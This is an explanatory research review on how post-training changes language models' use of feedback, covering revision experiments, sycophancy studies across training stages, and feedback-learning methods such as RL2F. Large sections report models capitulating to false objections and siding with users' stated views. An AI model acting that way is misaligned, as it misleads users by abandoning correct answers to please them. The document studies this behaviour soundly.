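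Models that repeated themselves more after training still usually solved more problems. Liu and colleagues trained five models on mathematics with single-turn rewards and measured success within five turns on nine test sets. Success rose in 37 of the 45 combinations of model and test set, because the models became better at solving problems in the first place. It fell in seven, all on multiple-choice tests, where trying another option is especially valuable. Qwen2.5 7B's success rate on GPQA, for instance, fell from 62.5% to 50.8%. Repetition may not be the only cause, since the models may also have lost some general knowledge while training on mathematics. Rewarding success over several attempts gave better results in most cases.

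### Responses to an exact correction

Jiang, Liu and colleagues, whose program reports every remaining error, measured the effect of informative feedback more directly. They gave base models and their instruction-tuned versions the same drafts and varied only the requested change in length, from removing 50 words to adding 50. The table shows the results on 48 texts they had set aside for confirmation.

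| Result of one revision | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | Qwen3 8B, base | Qwen3 8B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length changed in the right direction | 30.7% | 90.1% | 39.1% | 47.4% |
| Length stayed the same | 46.2% | 5.8% | 35.9% | 49.8% |
| Length changed in the wrong direction | 23.1% | 4.1% | 25.0% | 2.8% |
| Text ended up further from the target | 51.2% | 21.1% | 47.3% | 14.2% |

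The first three rows add up to 100%. The last row overlaps with them because a model can start in the right direction and overshoot.

Post-training clearly increased Llama's use of correct feedback, but its effect on Qwen was mixed. Both tuned models had almost stopped making changes in the wrong direction. Llama usually made the right kind of change instead, while Qwen more often left the length as it was and still failed to act on about half of the requests.

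The Llama base model seems to struggle with this task mainly because it has trouble turning information about the error into an edit, not because it fails to represent the error. The researchers tested this by training simple classifiers on the models' internal states just before the revision began. Using the base model's state, a classifier correctly identified whether the text was too long or too short 90% of the time, compared with 88% for the tuned version. However, a classifier may pick up information that the model itself doesn't use.

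They also copied weights from the tuned Llama into the base model. Copying eight of its 32 layers and the output layer raised the share of edits in the right direction from 25% to 81% on 96 test cases. But the size of the edits became less accurate, and the resulting model met every requirement in only 10 of 120 full runs. It is apparently easier to get a model to respond in the right direction than to make the correction that the feedback asks for.

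### One base model, stage by stage

These comparisons between base and tuned models cover post-training as a whole. The Tulu models allow a comparison between its stages, because the Allen Institute for AI released the model as it stood after each stage. Jiang, Liu and colleagues ran these versions through the full test with up to eight revisions, along with the Llama 3.1 8B base model they were trained from and Meta's own tuned version of it. All five models received the same plain-text format.

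| Version | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| Tulu 3, after SFT | 4.4% | 21.9% | 29.0% |
| Tulu 3, after DPO | 15.0% | 25.2% | 42.5% |
| Tulu 3.1, after RLVR | 12.5% | 28.5% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned by Meta | 47.7% | 46.5% | 91.0% |

These figures include first drafts that were already right, which matters most for the compositional tasks. In the study's main test, Meta's tuned model met every compositional requirement on its first draft 71% of the time. Exact-length tasks give better evidence about revision because first drafts rarely succeed, and none of the 19 models in the main test got more than 7.3% of them right. The rise from 4.4% to 15.0% after DPO therefore probably reflects better revision. This is the most direct sign in these experiments that preference optimization can help a model act on correct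 feedback.

That effect is modest, however, and the choice of post-training recipe matters more. Meta's version, which started from the same base model, beat the final Tulu model by 35 points on exact length, more than three times the largest difference between successive Tulu stages on these tasks.

Scores also depend on the format of the conversation. On exact length, Meta's chat model scored 47.7% in the common format and 79.0% in its own usual format. On compositional tasks, Tulu's final stage, RLVR, scored 3 points higher than the preceding DPO stage in the common format, but 16 points lower when both used their own. Jiang, Liu and colleagues say that neither comparison isolates the causal effect of a stage.

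### Effects that come from the data or the test

Two versions of a model that differ by one training stage also differ in the data used for that stage. Graf and colleagues varied the data while keeping the method fixed. In their comparison of answers in conversation and in isolation, Olmo 3 7B scored 30.1% after SFT. From there, DPO on single-turn data raised the score to 35.0%, while further SFT on 10,000 synthetic conversations raised it to 42.9% but lowered scores on tests of knowledge and instruction following. The comparison doesn't measure the use of corrections, but it shows that an apparent effect of SFT or DPO may depend on the training examples.

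A more extreme case comes from *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), in which researchers trained models towards one of two opposing positions and then instructed them to answer from either side. On multiple-choice questions, the rate at which instructions steered the answers fell from 88% for the base model to 27% after 48 training updates and 0.7% after 1,314. The loss was much smaller when the researchers removed the answer options, and the same model's free-text answers still leaned towards the requested side on average.

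Ordinary post-training can also weaken the influence of context. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compares base and instruction-tuned models on tasks that require adapting to specific information in the context. On the free-text tasks, the tuned version predicted the correct text less well in 117 of 144 comparisons and better in two. Tuned models could still use worked examples to perform general tasks. Neither study tests corrections, but a user's objection is also part of the context, so post-training might weaken its influence too.

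Normalized gain can also fall because a model has become better at solving problems unaided. Suppose a base model fails 60 out of 100 problems, 30 of them fairly easy and 30 hard. With a hint, it would solve 25 of the easy ones and five of the hard ones, a normalized gain of 0.50. After training, it solves all 30 easy problems unaided, and hints still help it solve five of the hard ones. The normalized gain is now 0.17, although the model uses hints on the remaining problems exactly as well as before. First-attempt accuracy and the use of feedback are separate abilities, as Cupiał and colleagues argue, but a change in first-attempt accuracy also changes the problems on which researchers can measure the use of feedback.

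Giving both versions of a model the same failed attempts and comments avoids this problem. The length experiment with fixed drafts did this, but it compared whole post-training recipes. The Llama 7B and Mistral experiments changed only the preference stage and its data, but they measured grounding acts. The Tulu comparison separated the training stages and used exact feedback, but each model revised its own drafts.

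Outside researchers usually can't make even these comparisons for closed models, because companies rarely release the base model or the versions between training stages. In the support conversations from *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, the instruct version of GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 29% of its messages, compared with 11% for the chat version and 12% for GPT-4. The difference is large, but it can't be attributed to RLHF because the models may differ in their data, training method and many other ways.

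The near-perfect revision scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 show that a model can still use exact feedback extremely well after modern post-training, but not which training stage produced this ability. To find out, a developer would have to save the model before and after preference optimization, give both versions identical drafts in the same format, and compare the effect of an informative correction with that of a neutral request to try again. The developer could then repeat preference optimization with and without corrections in the data to separate the effect of the method from that of the examples.

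## Giving in to wrong feedback, and where it comes from

Researchers measure selective responsiveness by objecting to both right and wrong answers from a model and reporting two rates. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that the model replaces with right ones, and the capitulation rate is the share of right answers that it replaces with wrong ones. A selective model has a high correction rate and a low capitulation rate, while a model that ignores its users scores zero on both.

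Capitulation is one form of sycophancy. Another is deference to a claim in the user's prompt, such as "I think the answer is B." In that case the model has no earlier answer to change, and taking the claim into account may be reasonable.

### How far an objection should move a model

Ignoring objections would be a mistake, since users object more often when something is wrong. Suppose a user objects to 80% of a model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. If the model gives its answer a probability $p$ of being right, Bayes' rule gives the probability after an objection:

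$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{0.2\,p}{0.2\,p + 0.8\,(1-p)}$$

A model that was 90% sure of its answer should now be about 69% sure and keep it, while one that was 60% sure should now be about 27% sure and reconsider. The threshold is an initial confidence of 80%, which an objection lowers to exactly 50%.

Reconsidering an answer doesn't always mean switching to another. On a question with four options, an answer with a 27% probability may still be the most likely one, if the other 73% is spread evenly over the remaining three.

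The calculation depends on how reliable the user is. If an expert objects to 95% of wrong answers and only 5% of right ones, even the model that was 90% sure should drop to 32%. If a user objects to everything, the objection contains no information and the model should ignore it. In many experiments the researchers object to every answer, but the model usually can't tell which kind of user it has.

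The model's confidence also has to be accurate. If only 70% of the answers it is "90% sure" of are right, the true probability that such an answer is right after the first user's objection is 37%, and the model will keep answers it should reconsider.

### Agreeing in tone and agreeing in substance

A polite reply can look like capitulation even when the model's assessment hasn't changed. If a user likes a poem that the model would otherwise rate as bad, the reply can acknowledge the poem's appeal and still point out serious flaws. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) call this combination receptive independence in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*. In social psychology, "receptiveness" means language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view, for example by acknowledging it or hedging one's own claims.

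The researchers took Reddit posts in which someone asks whether they behaved badly and the top comment says they did. They had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite the comments in a more receptive style while keeping the verdict, which it did in 97.9% of cases. The rewritten comments scored much higher on common measures of "social sycophancy", such as whether a reply validates the user's feelings or gives indirect advice. These measures are evidently affected by tone as well as deference.

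In an experiment with 200 participants, comments rewritten in a receptive style scored 1.50 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale, and 1.66 points higher among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong. A labeller who prefers the warmer of two replies may therefore be rewarding its tone rather than its agreement.

Isley and colleagues measured deference separately by comparing a model's verdict on a story told by the user with its verdict on the same story told neutrally in the third person. A score of 0.5 means the change of perspective makes no difference on average, and a higher score means the model is more lenient towards the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56.

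Tone and substance can still affect each other. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models first wrote their usual reply and then reworded it, they became more receptive but their scores barely changed, at 0.48 and 0.50.

Anthropic also reports in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. This improvement could come from better judgement or just from firmer answers. The Reddit test doesn't show which explanation holds for pushback either, because nobody objected to the models' verdicts.

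### The case against human preferences

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and optimizing a model's output against a reward model sometimes made the output less truthful.

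This gives some support to each step from the labeller's choice to the policy's behaviour. It also fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a model learned to accept false corrections because labellers hadn't noticed they were false. The problem has reached users too. In April 2025 OpenAI began withdrawing a GPT-4o update three days after releasing it, because the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

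But preference data can favor agreement without favoring error. *From Preference Data to Personalization* takes into account whether the user's claim is valid. In its three datasets, preferred replies validated the user somewhat more on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

The explanation also implies that models should become sycophantic when developers train them on preferences, and several studies have tested this stage by stage.

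### Claims in the prompt and objections in conversation

Early results from base models conflicted. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this agreement. In 2023, a blogger called nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's base models showed very little or no such agreement.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that such studies often measured different behaviours. They tested 13 model versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters: OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 at several training stages, and Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral before and after post-training. The questions were multiple choice, so they could read each option's probability directly from the model.

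They describe the effect of a claim with three quantities. The gap is the model's lead for its own answer $\hat{a}$ over the option $x$ that the claim names, measured as a difference in log-probability. The push is how much of that lead the claim removes, and a flip occurs when $x$ becomes the model's answer:

$$\text{gap} = \ln \frac{p(\hat{a})}{p(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{without claim}} - \text{gap}_{\text{with claim}}$$

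Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the named option 20%, a gap of 1.10 in log probability. A user's claim changes these to 40% and 45%, which flips the answer and moves the gap to −0.12, a push of 1.22. After post-training, the same model gives its answer 98% and the named option 0.5%, and the claim changes these to 85% and 12%. The push is now 3.32, nearly three times as large, but the answer stays the same. Someone who counted only changed answers would conclude that the model had become less open to influence.

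Real models showed a similar pattern. Post-training made a model's typical lead for its answer over the second most likely one about two to twenty times as large, while accuracy on most of the tests changed by only a few points. The released models gave their chosen answer a median probability of at least 0.89, well above their accuracy. A larger lead makes a model less likely to change its answer, whether the feedback corrects a mistake or gives bad advice.

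Within a model, "I think the answer is X" shifted the log-odds by a similar amount however confident the model was in its own answer. This is roughly consistent with Bayes' rule. In the earlier example, the user's statement should lower the log-odds of the model's answer by ln 4, or 1.39, at any level of confidence, which changes the model's choice only when that answer has a small lead.

Base models already gave some sources more weight than others. Yao and colleagues chose ten pairs of sources, such as a professor and a stranger who is "almost always wrong", and checked whether each base model and the released model trained from it ranked each pair the same way. They did in 196 of 200 cases. But much of the influence on the models' answers had nothing to do with credibility. Mentioning that B was one of the options had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that B was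 the answer.

The result was different in conversation, when the researchers replied to a model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could test generally dropped no more than 20% of even their loosely held right answers, and almost none of the fifth they held most firmly. Every post-trained version dropped more right answers than its base model did. The released models dropped more than half of their loosely held right answers and between 6% and 52% of the firmest fifth.

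Naming a wrong alternative was far more effective. Post-trained models adopted it in 12% to 52% of cases when the user suggested it before the question, and in 61% to 100% when the user suggested it after the model's answer. The table shows how often the suggestion overturned each model's most firmly held right answers.

| Model | Firmest fifth of right answers overturned |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2, after SFT, DPO and final training | All |
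| Llama 3.1 Instruct, Mistral Instruct | Nearly all |
| Tulu 3, depending on the stage | One third to three quarters |
| Llama 3.1 base | About half |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | About a quarter |
| Mistral base | Practically none |

Yao and colleagues say a model is complying, rather than weighing evidence, when its response to feedback doesn't depend on how certain it is of its answer. A model that treated every user as almost infallible would produce the same pattern and be equally unselective. Post-training doesn't always have this result, since Qwen2.5 Instruct resisted feedback on its firmest answers more than its base model did.

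They conclude that models learn to defer to a claim in the prompt during pretraining, and to give up an answer when the user objects during post-training. The evidence for post-training's role is strongest when the user objects without naming an alternative, because the Llama base model also gave up about half its answers when the user named one. Base models may keep their answers partly because they tend to repeat text already in the context. If so, keeping an answer after a bare objection isn't evidence of good judgement.

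Post-training increases capitulation, but it is unclear whether the preference stage is responsible. In the Tulu 3 series, the model capitulated most after SFT and less after DPO, while in the OLMo 2 series, capitulation grew at every stage.

### Three open training pipelines

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, make the case against the usual explanation most directly. They followed SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 through training with three tests:

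- SycEval asks mathematical and medical questions and then argues against the model's answer. The score is the capitulation rate.
- A set of opinion questions has users describe their views and ask the model for its own. The score is how often the model sides with the user, so 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in personal advice, using some of the measures that Isley and colleagues criticize.

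The table gives scores in percent. The preference stage used DPO for OLMo 3 and Tulu 3, and a related method for SmolLM3.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
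| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After SFT, every model already scored at least 92% of what it would score after the preference stage. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came after the preference stage, from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

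The scores for personal advice call for some caution because most of the increase after SFT came from validation and indirectness, which can be signs of a receptive manner. Base models were already likely to accept a user's questionable framing, and this tendency changed less.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They compared a model's internal activity when it agreed with a user and when it disagreed, and took the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". They then measured how strongly training examples activated it. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average in two of the three pipelines, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each pipeline were all SFT datasets.

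This part of the argument is weaker. The highest-scoring dataset for Tulu 3 consists of math word problems about named people, such as a Mr. Johnson who takes his children to the pool. SmolLM3's highest-scoring dataset contains summaries of friendly messages. The researchers note that such datasets have more named individuals and words like "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly track a cheerful or personal style. Preferred replies also scored higher than rejected ones in all three pipelines, as the usual explanation predicts.

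### Did the models become more selective?

Yang and colleagues also measured how often the models accepted true corrections. When a model's first answer was wrong, the rebuttal argued for the right one, in the same style and also with invented support. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of wrong answers to mathematical questions that the model corrected, and the second is the share of right answers it gave up.

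| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 83.7% / 65.6% | 47.9% / 37.0% | 40.5% / 30.7% | 48.9% / 25.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 72.2% / 76.8% | 38.1% / 46.9% | 40.4% / 53.5% | 37.8% / 60.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 66.9% / 54.6% | 43.3% / 27.6% | 73.5% / 23.0% | 62.3% / 24.6% |

SFT made all three models less likely to change an answer when challenged, whether the answer was right or wrong. The preference stage then affected them very differently. Tulu 3 corrected 30 percentage points more of its wrong answers and gave up slightly fewer right ones. SmolLM3 became somewhat less responsive to both true and false rebuttals. OLMo 3 gave up more right answers, and by the end of training it accepted false corrections far more often than true ones.

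On medical questions, the post-trained models accepted most rebuttals, whether their first answer was right or wrong. They gave up 70% to 87% of their right answers and corrected 77% to 86% of their wrong ones. They may have lacked the knowledge to tell which answers were right, although some of the changes could also come from errors by the judge model, which checked whether a long answer matched a reference text.

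Combining the results for mathematics and medicine can make a model seem to distinguish true corrections from false ones when it doesn't. After SFT, OLMo 3 corrected 76.4% of its wrong answers overall and gave up 60.5% of its right ones, but within each subject it accepted false corrections slightly more often than true ones. The overall figures look better because most of its right answers were in mathematics, where it changed its answers less often, and most of its wrong ones were in medicine.

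### Why the results for base models disagree

Llama 3.1 8B is the base model for Tulu 3, so both groups tested how it responds to pushback. Yao and colleagues found that it mostly kept its correct answers after a bare objection, while Yang and colleagues found that it gave up 59% of them. Their experiments differ in several ways that could explain the gap.

Every rebuttal in SycEval names an answer. One version does only that, and the others add a claim of expertise, an argument or an invented citation. When Yao and colleagues named an alternative after the model had answered, the Llama base model gave up about half its right answers, not far from 59%. Differences in what the user said may therefore explain much of the apparent conflict.

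Half of the SycEval rebuttals also come before the question, in a fresh prompt that doesn't include the model's earlier answer. A model that changes its answer in that case is deferring to a claim, which both groups find that base models do too. The capitulation score counts these changes together with those made in conversation.

The prompts matter too. Yang and colleagues ended the base models' conversational prompts with "Revised Answer:", which is most naturally followed by an answer that differs from the previous one. Yao and colleagues instead placed base models in the chat format of their post-trained versions and started the reply with "Answer:".

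Finally, one group read the probabilities of the answer letters, while the other had GPT-5.4 mini judge written answers. Reading probabilities avoids judging errors but gives the model no chance to reason. Written answers are closer to ordinary use, but base models often produce malformed ones, which the researchers had to filter out. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

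### Sycophancy from neutral preference data

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect from the preference stage. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected to the answers in 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to claims that a textbook or an expert disagreed. OLMo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same after the final stage. The researchers didn't test base models.

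The three sets of results agree better on direction than on size:

| | Yao and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Blank and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | Bare objection | Argument for a named answer | Objections of varying force, with no named answer |
| Tulu 3 at the DPO stage | Falls | Falls from 50.9% to 45.1% | Falls slightly |
| OLMo at the DPO stage | Rises (OLMo 2) | Rises from 60.5% to 63.8% (OLMo 3) | Rises from 12% to 32% (OLMo 3) |

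Preference optimization reduced capitulation with Tulu's data and increased it with OLMo's, so it evidently has no fixed effect. The increase under argued rebuttals may be small because OLMo 3 already gave in to them often after SFT, which left less room for growth.

The OLMo data contains almost nothing that looks like giving in to wrong feedback. Only 4% of its 260,000 pairs come from conversations with several turns, and a search found 11 pairs in which a user corrected a fact. In those 11, both the preferred and the rejected reply did what the user asked. Overall, preferred replies didn't agree with users more often than rejected ones. When exactly one reply in a pair accepted a user's false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time.

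The cause seems to be how the developers made the pairs. In about half of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller model. DPO makes replies typical of the larger model more likely relative to those typical of the smaller one. Blank and colleagues argue that this moves the student towards the larger model's general behaviour, including habits that no single example shows.

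They tested this by training 15 more student models on replies from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the writers' capitulation rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. When Qwen3-32B was the preferred writer, the student capitulated in 35% of cases. Swapping the labels so that Qwen3-0.6B was preferred, with the same prompts and replies, reduced this to 0.6%.

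Comparison between the replies seems to be essential. SFT on the preferred replies alone produced less than half of DPO's increase in capitulation, while six other contrastive methods increased it at least as much as DPO did. Removing suspicious examples hardly helped, even when the researchers removed 60,000. Tulu 3's original data, for which GPT chose between replies from a pool of models, didn't increase capitulation. When Blank and colleagues replaced those replies with ones from the two Qwen models, the student's capitulation rate more than doubled.

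So the preference stage can make a model give in to wrong feedback even if no one preferred agreement. OLMo 3's preference labels came from a GPT judge or a rule about which model wrote the reply, Tulu 3's came from a GPT judge, and SmolLM3 reused Tulu 3's preference data. These studies are limited in what they can show about RLHF in its original sense, because none of the three pipelines is a direct test of labels from human workers, which Sharma and colleagues examined.

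Human preferences could also have affected the SFT stage indirectly. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, stronger models wrote much of the SFT data, and those models had already been through preference training. An open model could have learned their habits by imitation before its own preference training began.

### Room to reason before answering

Neither Yao and colleagues nor Blank and colleagues let models reason before responding to an objection. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) tested whether this matters. Each model first chose an option without reasoning. Lee then wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", let the model reply up to a certain length, and read its final choice. The questions came from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

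| Model and test | Maximum reply, in tokens | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
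| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |

Pushback clearly improved the Qwen models' accuracy when replies were long, but left it unchanged or slightly lower when they were short. The improvement came from the models correcting more wrong answers. They gave in almost as often with long replies as with short ones, and Qwen3-4B gave in more often on MMLU.

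Whether pushback helps overall also depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If $a$ is the initial accuracy, $c$ the correction rate and $k$ the capitulation rate, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

This is positive when $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with long replies, the threshold was 76% and the initial accuracy was 66%, so pushback helped. A model with the same two rates that started at 90% would lose about 8 points of accuracy, because it had more right answers to lose.

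The objection may not explain all of the improvement. The models chose their first answer without reasoning and their last one after up to 1,024 tokens, and Lee didn't include a neutral request to think again, which might have produced many of the same corrections. The results show that a test with very short replies can make a model look unable to correct itself, but they don't show how much the user's doubt contributed.

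Reasoning also didn't make the models fully selective about which answers they dropped. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B dropped 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence. A model with accurate confidence would have kept all of them when facing the user from the Bayesian example.

Small details of the format can completely change whether a model appears to give in. When Lee made OLMo 2 7B Instruct answer the objection immediately, by starting its reply with "The answer is (", it never changed an answer, right or wrong. Yao and colleagues used almost the same objection on the same model but started the reply with "Answer:", and it dropped more than half of its loosely held right answers. Lee also used a compressed version of the model, which may explain part of the difference. When OLMo 2 had room for a full reply, it opened about 80% of its replies on MMLU with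 a concession such as "You're right" but dropped only 19.7% of its right answers, so judging by the opening alone would greatly overestimate how often it gave in.

Lee also tried to stop Qwen3-4B from capitulating by altering its internal activity while it processed the objection. When the model answered immediately, this cut the capitulation rate from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5%. Applying the change only where a classifier predicted that the first answer was right raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points. With perfect knowledge of which answers were right, the gain would have been 6.9 points.

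## Training models to use feedback within a dialogue

In most post-training, any change in how a model uses feedback is a side effect, but several research groups have trained models specifically to use feedback better. In their methods, a model attempts a task, reads a comment on the attempt and tries again, and is rewarded for eventually succeeding. As in RL², the model receives feedback before an attempt that counts towards the reward, so training can favour acting on that feedback well.

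### Lessons with a teacher that knows the answer

Klissarov and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, call their method RL2F, for reinforcement learning with language feedback. It turns problems with checkable answers into lessons:

1. The student model attempts a problem, and a program checks the answer.
2. If the answer is right, the student earns a reward of 1 and the lesson ends.
3. If the answer is wrong, a teacher model reads the conversation together with the reference solution, or the results of hidden tests for code. It then writes a comment meant to guide the student without revealing the answer.
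4. The student tries again with the whole conversation in its context. If it runs out of turns, it earns nothing.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the student's weights, so that replies from successful lessons become more likely.

The teacher can be a copy of the student, because its advantage comes from seeing the solution. Using a text search and a judge model, the researchers found that teachers had apparently revealed the solution in 0.3% of cases.

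They first trained Gemma 3 12B on competition mathematics. RL2F, ordinary single-turn reinforcement learning and SFT all improved its first attempts by similar amounts, but the RL2F version improved more than the others as the teacher's comments accumulated. They then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model from 2025, on harder problems. On HardMath2, a set of applied mathematics problems from a graduate class, the trained Flash model nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro when both had a teacher.

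The table shows how Gemini 2.5 Flash did with a teacher on three tasks outside mathematics, after training on mathematics alone.

| Task | Original | Single-turn training | RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| Codeforces (contest programming) | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Linguini | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |
| Average | 31.9% | 31.9% | 38.9% |

Single-turn training made no difference on average, while RL2F added 7 points, about two thirds of which came from Linguini. But the comparison lacks a retry baseline. Cupiał and colleagues showed that retries alone can account for much of such a gain, so RL2F may partly have taught the model to try something new regardless of the comment's content.

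Klissarov and colleagues also tested the model on ten tasks without a teacher, where the only feedback came from the task itself, such as which letters of a Wordle guess are right. The RL2F version beat both the original and the single-turn version on seven of them and scored about 5 points higher on average. Most of its lead over the original came from three tasks: sorting words into groups (53% to 72%), navigating a maze (75% to 87.5%) and decoding a circuit (18% to 26%). On the circuits, single-turn training did better, at 32%. On code editing, the score fell from 21% to 19%.

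### In-context plasticity

Klissarov and colleagues suggest that RL2F works by increasing in-context plasticity, a model's ability to change its predictions in response to new information in the conversation. Researchers normally use "plasticity" for a network's ability to keep learning through changes to its weights.

The main example is a HardMath2 problem about how the solution of a differential equation behaves when $x - t$ is large. The original Gemini 2.5 Flash answered $-1/(x-t)$, which shrinks to zero. The teacher commented that the mistake was probably assuming that the solution becomes small. After reasoning about this comment, the model repeated its answer exactly. After a second comment, it repeated the answer without any reasoning. The RL2F version began with the same wrong answer, then tried the constant $(\sqrt{5}-1)/2$, and on its third attempt gave the accepted answer, $1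 + 1/\sqrt{x-t}$.

This striking contrast doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the two students received different comments. The teacher told the RL2F version that the solution didn't have to tend to zero. Its second comment to the original model was much less helpful, suggesting that the model add a correction term to its wrong answer. Plasticity, like responsiveness, is useful only if the model is selective about which feedback it accepts.

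### Learning to predict the comments

In a variant of RL2F, the student also learns to predict the teacher's comments from the conversation, without seeing the solution. The trained model can then criticize and revise its own attempts. Klissarov and colleagues found that this model improved more over several rounds of self-criticism than models without such training. It also did better than a model whose teacher could see the solution.

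That is surprising, because the teacher has information that the self-critic lacks. The researchers hypothesize that learning from well-informed comments keeps the model out of the loops that biased self-criticism often causes. Predicting comments also gives the model a much denser training signal than a single reward for the whole lesson, since it learns from every token of every comment.

*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) applies a similar idea to users. Before showing a draft, the assistant predicts how the user would reply to it, for example with a correction or a request for clarification, and uses the prediction to revise the draft. These predictions are hard to train because the user replies only to the draft the assistant shows, so the researchers afterwards ask a simulated user how it would have replied to each discarded draft, and train the model on those replies too.

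### Social meta-learning

In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, an overlapping team (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of training with more controls. The method's name, social meta-learning, comes from research on how children learn to learn from other people. The team trained Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 500 others.

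One experiment compared an offline and an online version of this training. In the offline version, the original model goes through a set of lessons and is then trained with SFT on its own replies from the successful ones. In the online version, the model keeps generating new lessons as it changes, and is trained on them with GRPO, using eight lessons per problem and a discount factor of 0.7 per turn, so that later success is worth less. Online training improved the use of feedback much more. One likely reason is that the online model practises on the mistakes it currently makes, while the offline model only imitates conversations that the original model could already have.

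A lesson with several attempts takes more computation than a single answer, which could give social meta-learning an unfair advantage. Cook and colleagues therefore gave single-turn reinforcement learning four times as many attempts per problem, 32 instead of 8. The two models did about equally well on their first attempt, but the one trained on lessons outperformed the other as the conversation continued. It kept improving over ten turns, although its training lessons had no more than four.

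The researchers also measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer after each comment. This probability rose during the conversation for a model trained on successful dialogues, but showed no clear trend for the original model. This measure is better evidence of responsiveness than a success rate because a lucky guess can't affect it.

Stronger teachers gave more useful comments at test time, but a student trained with a copy of its original self as the teacher learned to use feedback about as well as one trained with a stronger model.

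Training also helped when the user supplied information gradually instead of correcting mistakes, even though all the training problems had been complete from the start. On mathematics problems from the Lost in Conversation test, which splits each problem into pieces, accuracy was 62.7% for the original model, 63.7% after single-turn reinforcement learning, 67.1% after offline lessons and 69.9% after online lessons. The model still did much better when it received the whole problem at once, scoring 92.0% before training and 94.1% after online lessons. The gap between the two formats shrank only from 29 to 24 points.

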